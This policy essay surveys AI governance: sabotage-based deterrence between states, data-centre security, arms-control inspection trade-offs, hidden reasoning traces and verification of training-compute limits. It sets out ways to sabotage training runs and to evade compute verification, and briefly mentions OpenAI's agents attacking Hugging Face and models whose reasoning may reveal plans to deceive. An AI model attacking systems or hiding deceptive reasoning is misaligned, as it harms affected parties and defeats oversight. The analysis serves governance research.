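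### Deterring superintelligence with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use mutual vulnerability to prevent a race to superintelligence. They propose that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". A state might begin by secretly sabotaging a rival's training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres.

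The proposal has five premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals won't believe a promise to use it peacefully.
3. They can see the dangerous stage coming.
4. They can disable the project in time.
5. The leading state would rather slow down than risk a war.

The main warning sign for the third premise would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. On the fourth premise, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, that most AI labs have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

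In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely deterrence is to work if the US leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, there is a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the US will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of success. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how several steps can each be fairly likely and still be unlikely to all happen.

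### When security weakens deterrence

If the US protected its data centres and model weights from China's best hackers, China would find it much harder to steal a model or sabotage a training run. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore draw a lesson from the ABM Treaty and advise superpowers to secure their data centres against terrorists but not against each other.

Many security experts recommend the opposite. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls for a standard that would eventually protect data centres from sophisticated state attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities designed to keep such attackers away from AI models, partly by using equipment that lets data travel in only one direction, and concludes that companies could build them with existing technology. Although these facilities are for running models rather than training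 them, a recursion would consist largely of running AI models that do research. The same defences could therefore protect the work that Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to keep exposed.

A data centre can be protected from theft without being protected from sabotage. Stealing a model means getting its weights out of the building, but a saboteur may only need to cut the power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that an attacker can take a large group of chips offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. States are already willing to attack data centres in wartime. Iranian state media said the country's forces had targeted one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

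A company could therefore guard its weights closely and still leave its project easy to stop. The drawback of better cybersecurity is that it removes a rival's less violent options first. Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, partly because a rival that can use a cyberattack has less need to use a missile.

Weak security is also dangerous. If a company leaves a hole open for a foreign intelligence service, a criminal may find it. Even theft by a state may not bring stability. One defender of the proposal counts such theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. A narrower gap might calm a state that fears domination, but if the danger is that people will lose control of AI, a second country with the same model increases that danger.

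### Would the threat work?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a country can see missiles coming. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no such trigger, because a country could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, as Claude gradually took over more of Anthropic's programming, a foreign government would have struggled to say what percentage was too high.

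Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. Nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US has never said exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. This is a fair point about threats in general, but everyone would know if the grid shut down, whereas rivals have to infer what is happening inside an AI lab. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that they can do so reliably. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to a war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence.

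Timing is another problem. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a state that waits to respond until AI does all the research may have too little time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most forecasts, getting from that point to superintelligence would take months or years.

MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

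The threat of an attack on its AI programme may not deter a state from racing. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state that gives in loses its programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well keep racing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful because the racing state has to spend money on protection and may choose safer methods. Its rivals also learn what it intends if it ignores repeated warnings. These effects could plausibly slow a race, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the threat would prevent one.

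MIRI's draft treaty sets limits at an earlier stage, on the production and concentration of advanced chips, because rivals can monitor these more easily.

### A silo or a shield?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors have learned the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace lasted because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first official policy. Mazarr wants the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to harden and disperse their data centres in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also treats a resilient AI industry as a source of stability.

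The Cold War offers evidence for both sides. The superpowers limited interceptors, but they also put missiles in concrete silos and on submarines. The silos and submarines were reassuring because a country that expects its weapons to survive an attack doesn't have to fire them in a hurry.

Whether protecting data centres makes rivals less secure depends on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If so, hardening data centres protects a valuable industry and removes a temptation to attack it. But if recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into the power to disarm a rival, the same defences would protect the leading country while it did so. AI's faster progress in 2026 makes recursive self-improvement easier to imagine, but several companies advanced together, which doesn't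 fit a lasting monopoly.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of a simple game between the US and China, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This supports the prediction that states will sabotage each other, but not the hope that sabotage will keep the peace. The game becomes less stable when Root adds pre-emptive strikes and powerful new weapons. Shared dangers such as misalignment could make cooperation possible.

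### Defences that don't threaten rivals

A useful test is to ask whether a defence would make it safer for its owner to attack first.

| Defence | Would it help its owner strike first? |
|---|---|
| Clean indoor air and disease monitoring | Very little |
| Vaccines shared with other countries | Very little |
| Secret vaccines against an unusual pathogen | Yes, if the owner planned to release it |
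| Patches for widely used civilian software | Very little |
| Protection of model weights from criminals | Very little |
| Data centres that can survive a superpower's attack | Yes, if AI could disarm a rival |
| Missile defence | Yes, especially against a small arsenal |

Whether a defence makes rivals less secure depends as much on whether it is shared as on the technology. A patch for Firefox also protects Chinese users, and a vaccine whose design is published also protects other countries' soldiers. Patches close some routes that foreign spies use, but they don't stop rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

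Some defences make both sides safer. A country whose nuclear forces could survive an attack by a more advanced AI would have less reason to sabotage or bomb a rival's project. Delaney notes that a country can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by isolating them from outside networks. The US should therefore welcome such precautions in China, even though they protect weapons aimed at American cities.

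The conflict is *avoidable* in public health and civilian software if governments do the work openly and share the results. It is *reducible* in frontier AI security. Companies can protect their weights from thieves while governments keep large data centres visible and away from cities, but they would have to accept some foreign spying and a risk of physical attack. The conflict is *unavoidable* if a state wants to make its AI project immune to sabotage while it seeks the power to disarm its rivals, because the defence would remove those rivals' last chance to stop it.

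## Why openness and secrecy are both needed

A company that secures its data centres against spies also makes them harder for treaty inspectors to check. An agreement to limit AI works only if each party can see what the others are doing, but nonproliferation and security require developers to hide model weights, training methods and the details of their facilities. Anyone who wants both a working agreement and strong security has to decide what developers should show and to whom.

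### The inspection window

Governments have faced the same problem with weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons when an agreement would save both money. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a country can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. But such inspectors learn much more than whether the country is cheating.

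An agreement therefore has to keep inspection between a minimum and a maximum. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather exploit the information, by attacking or building more weapons, than keep the agreement. Any level between these limits will work. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

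An agreement needs more openness when cheating would quickly bring a large advantage, or when the banned activity looks like a legal one. A country can accept less openness when it keeps other secrets in the places that inspectors need to visit. If spies and satellites already reveal enough, the parties don't need inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct UN inspectors. The inspectors needed access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the US was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the US invaded in 2003.

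Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, since nobody could hide a ship that took years to build. They reached no agreement on aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would discover how low its military supplies were.

In the early 1980s, the US proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two countries later agreed to less intrusive inspections, which made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

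These cases show that governments worried about what inspectors might learn, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Coe and Vaynman argue that good enough inspection makes good intentions unnecessary. This is a strong argument where the concern is secret cheating, but governments can also change their aims after they sign. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s after political changes at home.

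Political change can also help countries agree to arms control. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they concluded their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make such agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### A window for AI

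Suppose the US and China agree not to train models above a certain size, and each may inspect the other's data centres. A country that secretly trains a banned model gains 30 if it gets away with it and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. If *q* is the chance that they catch it, cheating doesn't pay when

30(1 − *q*) < 20*q*

so inspectors need more than a 60% chance of success. Suppose also that keeping the agreement is worth 40 to the inspecting country. It will break the agreement if it can gain more than that by using what its inspectors have learned. All the values here are illustrative.

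| What inspectors can see | Chance of catching a cheater | Value of the secrets they learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power lines, by satellite | 30% | 0 | Cheating pays |
| Chip counts and total computing used as well | 70% | 15 | The agreement holds |
| Training code and records as well | 90% | 50 | The inspecting country exploits the secrets |

Only the middle level falls inside the window. If AI becomes so powerful that a secret model is worth 80, inspectors need more than an 80% chance of catching a cheater. Chip counts then reveal too little and training records still reveal too much, so the window closes unless both countries also value the agreement more. This is a reason to negotiate before the banned models become extremely valuable.

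AI probably requires a high minimum level of openness. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's warning in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". AI chips are also general-purpose, much like the aircraft factories of the 1930s.

Governments can reduce how much inspectors need to see by banning more than the things they fear. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell civilian lorries from army ones, though the economic cost would have been enormous. MIRI's draft treaty takes a milder form of this approach by limiting nearly all large training runs instead of trying to identify the dangerous ones.

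They can also raise the maximum by keeping other secrets at separate sites. A data centre that serves both the armed forces and an AI company holds more secrets, so inspections would be easier to accept if the military work were done elsewhere.

### Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Inspectors who count chips also learn how close a rival is. That knowledge can be dangerous, according to the race model in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, each team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins, so a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions and accepting a greater risk of disaster.

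A team can add 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. Its skill varies at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For two teams, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity | Maximum skill (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
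|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams know each other's skill as well as their own, they cut precautions if their skills are close. When each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so openness is more dangerous in the first two rows. In the last row, skill varies so little that every team is weak enough to take big risks, and openness helps when the teams learn that one is clearly ahead.

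Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but it isn't much use as a policy because AI companies know a good deal about their own abilities.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this with an element of luck. In their model of two states, a state whose score is *d* points higher wins with probability

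1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. If *m* is extremely large, the model behaves like the earlier one.

In one example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* rises above about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.5, half of what a state could gain by dropping all its precautions, gives it a 95% chance of winning. At lower values, cutting corners improves a state's chances less, so states that discover they are close have less reason to do it. States that discover they are far apart still compete less, so openness makes the race safer overall.

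The Cold War illustrates both effects. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the US learned in 1961 that the Soviets had only 4 such missiles, it had already built 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented some of this buildup. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite in 1957, the US learned that the race was close and hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not an independent test of it.

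Whether openness is safer for AI depends largely on recursive self-improvement. If it could turn a lead of a few weeks into a permanent one, the race would be highly decisive, and telling closely matched companies how close they are could be dangerous. If progress stays gradual, the later model suggests that openness is safer. Companies also reveal a lot about their position whenever they release an AI system, so inspectors might add less to the danger of disclosure than the theoretical models imply.

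Neither model lets the competitors agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can prevent the trust needed for such an agreement. The same information could therefore speed up an unrestrained race but also help competitors agree to end it. *The IAEA Solution* models a different kind of openness, in which the leading country shares some technical discoveries and the country behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

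### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the US had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. Both countries proposed putting atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies why the negotiations failed.

An American committee had proposed that a UN agency own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear facilities, because the committee thought inspections alone wouldn't be enough. The US would hand over its facilities and bombs in stages. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the UN that June, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no right of veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step.

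Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans didn't know how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. The plan required it to reveal this information while the US kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the US could take the information and then abandon the plan. The US could also have used the information to choose targets, and some American generals favoured a preventive attack, so the Soviet Union had reason to accept very little inspection.

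The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite fault. It required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, kept the veto and left punishment to each country's own courts. The US would have given up its monopoly with little assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building a bomb. In December, ten countries voted for the American plan, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

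Secrecy also led the Americans to misjudge their own position. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, convinced President Truman that the US monopoly would last a long time. Secrecy rules kept scientists who expected a Soviet bomb within a few years from properly challenging him. In January 1946, military planners drew up a war plan that needed 196 atomic bombs, but the US had about seven at the end of that year.

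Yet Groves also approved the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Americans had built the bomb. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The report described methods the Soviets wanted to copy and helped their programme, while American planners lacked a number they needed.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would probably have failed even with better planning. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and the two countries were quarrelling over Europe. A fairer order of disclosure might therefore not have saved the plan, but the proposed order clearly favoured the Americans. An American demand that China open its data centres before the US opened its own would repeat that mistake. No country has a monopoly on frontier AI like the one the US had on the atomic bomb in 1946, so it should be easier for both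 sides to disclose at the same time.

### Sorting information by who can use it

The Smyth Report suggests asking how much a piece of information would help people who oversee AI and how much it would help people who want to copy it. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Information | Value to overseers | Value to imitators | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | High | Low, without details of the attack | The public, once developers have fixed the fault |
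| Safety test results | High | Low to moderate | The public, except for dangerous details |
| Total computing used | High, if an agreement limits it | Moderate | Inspectors |
| Training methods | Moderate to high | High | A few evaluators |
| Weights | Moderate | Very high | Evaluators, on the developer's own computers |

Incident reports are the easiest to share. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Amodei drew on its findings to argue for slower development. Other companies can look for the same fault in their own agents without learning how OpenAI trained its models.

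Safety test results need careful handling, because a report that a model can do something dangerous also shows rivals that the capability is within reach. Disclosing the total computing used to train a model helps in checking a limit on training, but it also helps competitors work out how close they are to matching that model. Inspectors could instead report only whether a company had stayed within the limit.

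Sharing safety methods can be harder than sharing results. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety that found countries needed close cooperation and a lot of trust to share complex safety technology, because sharing it risked exposing each country's sensitive information. For example, an AI company could publish a simple test for deception, but helping a rival build that test into a training process might require both companies to reveal how they train their models.

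Keeping a training method secret may only delay imitators. Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project despite its strict security, and one researcher in Hatz's review expects important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate. But as long as the method stays secret, overseers can't examine it.

### Hidden reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Someone who reads it may notice that a model has misunderstood its task or plans to break a rule. But according to research quoted in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026), leading companies now conceal this reasoning to protect their intellectual property and limit leaks.

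Imitators want models' hidden reasoning, which can help them reproduce what a model can do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) describes an effort that began by early July to extract such reasoning from the company's models.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented such copying as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because it can spread dangerous abilities. OpenAI tested this by training smaller models on coding and security work. Models that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI also said that its new protections cut the success rate of one kind of extraction from 54% to 0.2% in its own tests.

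O'Shei objects that customers need to read the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. If they can't, a mistake may go on for longer and do more damage.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking a company's claims about how its model reasons. They can run and study open-weight models themselves, but those are some months behind closed models and may have different faults. In the worst case, determined imitators would steal the reasoning while honest researchers still couldn't see it.

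OpenAI's experiment suggests one compromise, which is to show everyone summaries. Summaries give imitators less to learn from, but they may leave out the sentence that revealed a model's plan to deceive. Companies could show the full text to vetted researchers and limit how much each can copy. An imitator usually needs a great many examples to train a model, whereas a researcher may find evidence of deception in a few hundred. This access would reduce the harm from secrecy but not eliminate it, because the companies would still choose who examines them.

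### What can embedded evaluators tell the public?

Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than the company would publish. Under Amodei's proposal, they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using outside monitors to widen the inspection window. In principle, a monitor could look at everything and report only whether a party had kept its promise. But both sides have to trust the monitor. One side may suspect the monitor of covering up violations, while the other may fear that spies will use it, as happened in Iraq. METR's team at Anthropic may reassure other American companies, but the Chinese government is unlikely to rely on a small group of evaluators whom Anthropic invited.

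The public also depends on what evaluators are allowed to disclose. For example, METR's October assessment of Anthropic included its conclusions about risk but left out most of its best evidence.

A public safety report is much less useful if the company can remove conclusions as well as evidence. Suppose 20% of companies have a serious safety problem and evaluators always find it. If companies could suppress three quarters of these findings, a company with a clean public report would still have a 16% chance of a serious problem, so readers would learn very little from the report. If companies could remove only evidence, readers could trust a clean report as much as they trusted the evaluators.

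Even then, outside experts couldn't check the evaluators' reasoning. A second team or a government agency could read the full version, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Evaluators also remember what they have seen, and some may later work for a competitor.

The conflict between openness and secrecy is mostly *avoidable* for incident reports and many safety results, because companies can remove the few details that would help an attacker. It is *reducible* for training methods and hidden reasoning, but only by relying on a small group of people with special access. It is *unavoidable* if inspectors can't tell a banned training run from a legal one without learning secrets that their own government would be tempted to use.

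## Ways to verify an agreement without revealing secrets

If inspectors could confirm that a training run was legal without learning how it worked, they would have no secrets for their government to exploit. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. To check that a country is dismantling its warheads, they have to know that each object they inspect is a real warhead, but no country will let a rival study its designs.

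### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

One solution is a machine that measures a warhead, hides the data and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* why both sides might distrust such a machine. The host country fears that it will leak the design, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green.

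The three researchers wanted a machine that never records the secret. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a **zero-knowledge proof**, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number, without telling him the number.

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. Within each pair, she puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets.
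2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that they match.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags.

Bob can't work out what was in the bags, because he never learned what was in the last two buckets. Alice could prepare one unequal pair to hide a difference between the bags, but she would succeed only if Bob left that pair until last. Her chance is 1 in 10, and if they repeat the whole procedure, her chance of succeeding both times is 1 in 100.

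For a warhead, neutrons take the place of marbles. Inspectors compare the test object with a reference warhead that they know is genuine. A machine fires neutrons at each object, and detectors on the far side count how many pass through at each point. Normally, these counts would form a picture of the warhead's interior, so the host secretly loads a starting count into every detector.

Suppose 3,000 neutrons would reach one detector through a genuine warhead. The host sets that detector to start at 2,000, so it ends at 5,000. The host chooses the other starting counts in the same way, so a genuine warhead produces 5,000 at every detector. The inspectors can look at all the final counts and see only a blank image. If someone has removed plutonium, more neutrons get through in some places and the image is no longer blank.

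A dishonest host could choose starting counts that make a fake look blank. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on which object. A set designed for the fake has an even chance of being used on the reference warhead, where it gives the wrong image. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

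*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) sets out in full a method for verifying warheads by comparison without revealing secrets. In computer simulations, an early version exposed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the substitution of lead. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later made the comparison work on physical test objects, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

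The method shows that two objects match, which is easier than showing that something never happened. A country can provide a warhead for testing, but there is no object it can provide to prove that it didn't train an AI model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies the difficulty of proving such negative claims as one of the main challenges for AI agreements.

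### People, proofs and equipment

In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by researchers from the US, China and other countries (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It recommends turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector can verify that a model passed certain tests before its release, but not that a company develops AI responsibly.

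Three complementary approaches could help verify an agreement without revealing secrets. Oversight-based verification relies on people, such as inspectors and auditors. Proof-based verification relies on records and calculations that are hard to fake, and infrastructure-based verification relies on equipment in or around AI chips. The table gives an example of each.

| | Oversight-based | Proof-based | Infrastructure-based |
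|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The company ran the agreed safety tests | A training run used the declared code, data and amount of computing | The chips in a data centre did only the declared work |
| **What the inspector learns** | Whatever staff show or tell them | Ideally, only whether the claim is true | Ideally, only whether the equipment found a discrepancy |
| **What both sides must trust** | The inspectors and witnesses | The method of proof and the computers that check it | The chips, sensors and other devices |
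| **Maturity** | Usable now, but unreliable against a determined cheater | Researchers can still fool some methods | Some parts exist, but complete systems need years of work |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that fit these approaches fairly well. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

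Governments could start using the first three methods soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, a project with 2,000 staff has about an 86% chance of exposure, compared with 2% for a project with 20. AI may make these methods less effective by doing work that would otherwise require more people to know the secret.

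A zero-knowledge proof of a training run would reveal much less than an interview. However, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) found that the cryptographic methods then available were too inefficient for the largest runs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes repeating a random sample of the work on computers with no outside connection, with cryptographic methods as a fallback.

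Several layers of verification can be useful even if none is reliable alone. If two independent layers each have a 40% chance of catching a cheater, together they have a 64% chance. But a country that hides an entire data centre can evade every device installed in its declared ones, so adding devices there doesn't help detect the hidden one.

### Checking a limit on training from start to finish

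Suppose the US and China agree that neither will train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Shavit proposed a way inspectors could check compliance, and later researchers have suggested ways to work around some of its weaknesses.

Inspectors need to know who owns AI chips before they can check how the chips were used. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors could watch the production lines at these facilities, give each chip an identity number and record every sale in a shared directory. Factories would also have to account for any unfinished chips that went missing before packaging.

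One way to verify an agreement is to record how chips are used. At random moments, software built into each chip copies part of the model from the chip's memory. The developer keeps the copy, while the chip stores a *hash*, a short code calculated from the copy. If the developer later alters the copy, the hash no longer matches. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew it in advance could briefly load a harmless model.

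Many existing chips don't have the necessary security features, so Baker and colleagues suggest attaching devices to them, such as taps that record the data passing between chips.

**Inspecting a sample.** Inspectors then choose chips from the directory, check that nobody has tampered with them and read the hashes. The owner can send the chips to a neutral site so that inspectors never enter the data centre. If 1% of the chips hold evidence of a banned run, the chance of missing all of them after checking *s* random chips is about 0.99*ˢ*. Checking 230 chips therefore gives a 90% chance of finding at least one with evidence.

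A smaller training run uses a smaller share of the world's chips, so inspectors need more inspections to find it. The table gives Shavit's estimates of how many chips inspectors would have to check each year to have a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. The estimates assume chips like Nvidia's H100.

| Size of the run in operations | If there are 100,000 chips | If there are 10 million chips |
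|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²³ | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that, allowing for faster chips, about 232 inspectors could enforce a worldwide limit near 10²⁵ operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would require about ten times as many inspectors, so a strict halt would be much harder to enforce by sampling alone.

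**Rerunning part of the work.** A hash proves that a copy is authentic but doesn't show how much training produced the model. The developer therefore keeps a full record of each run, including the data, the settings and versions of the model saved during training. Inspectors choose some pairs of consecutive versions and repeat only the training between them. If the result is close to the later version, that part of the record is probably genuine.

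Inspectors can check a developer's run without seeing its secrets by using a small group of chips that both sides trust and that have no connection to the outside world. The developer loads the data, the chips run the check, and the inspectors learn only whether the check succeeded and whether the run was within the limit.

A developer might report one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Inspectors can prevent this by requiring every model to start from random numbers that the inspectors can reproduce. Other tricks are harder to stop because repeated training never gives exactly the same result, so inspectors have to allow small differences. Researchers have created false records that passed earlier versions of the test.

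Even if every declared run is genuine, the same chips might have done other work in secret. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did, then comparing that figure with the declared total.

The estimate would have to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a month at full speed, so an error of 4% could hide a run at the limit.

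**Looking for undeclared sites.** Finally, inspectors have to find undeclared data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes methods that need a country's permission, such as on-site inspections, from those that need little or none, such as satellites and spies. If chips listed in the directory are missing, investigators could take that as a sign to look for a hidden site.

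Governments could start by verifying that chips only run approved models and do no training. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in this approach. It is probably easier than verifying a limit on training, but it suits a complete pause in training. Lui warns against relying on it too heavily, because governments that want some training to continue would need the harder method.

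### Which safety research can rivals share?

Both countries are more likely to trust a verification device if they helped design it. But working together may teach a rival something useful or give it a chance to interfere.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of joint safety research. It could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival more than its partner, expose other national secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They assess four research areas against these risks and conclude that the first two in the table are the most suitable for cooperation.

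| Research area | An important risk |
|---|---|
| Verification methods | A partner learns about sensitive hardware or builds in a hidden flaw |
| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents | A government shapes the standard to favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers for safety research | A partner uses it to build more capable AI |
| Methods for evaluating models | A technique for revealing a model's full abilities also makes it more useful |

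Protocols are fairly safe to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testing for dangerous abilities requires techniques that also help developers build better models. For instance, researchers found that asking a model to think step by step improved its performance on many tasks. Rivals could still work together on less sensitive tests, such as those for false or biased answers.

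Verification research can avoid much of this problem because a method for measuring the computing used in a training run doesn't make the model better. Rivals have also shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

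The danger specific to verification is a backdoor that lets one side fake its compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the technology openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Shavit, however, wants inspectors to keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that cheaters can't prepare for them. These recommendations are compatible if the equipment's design is public and only the inspectors' choice of tests is secret.

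Bucknall and colleagues ranked kinds of cooperation by how risky they judged each to be. They didn't try to measure how much each would improve safety, so the least risky projects to share may not be the most valuable.

### What the technology can't yet do

Hidden sites are probably the most serious weakness. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 150,000 unfound if there were 10 million. A secret site would need only 5,000 H100s to perform 10²⁵ operations in 23 days at full speed, or in about two months at a more realistic 40%. The chips would use roughly 3.5 megawatts, far less than the data centres that are easy to see from space. Inspectors would have a better chance of catching larger violations, which need more chips or more time.

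Better training methods reduce the computing needed to train a given model, by a factor of three each year according to the figure MIRI cites. At that rate, governments would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level within two years to stop the same model, and inspectors would need about nine times as many samples. Researchers can also look for better methods in small experiments that use too little computing to detect. Shavit points out that if someone trains a banned model in secret, others can copy it and run it on ordinary hardware without inspectors noticing.

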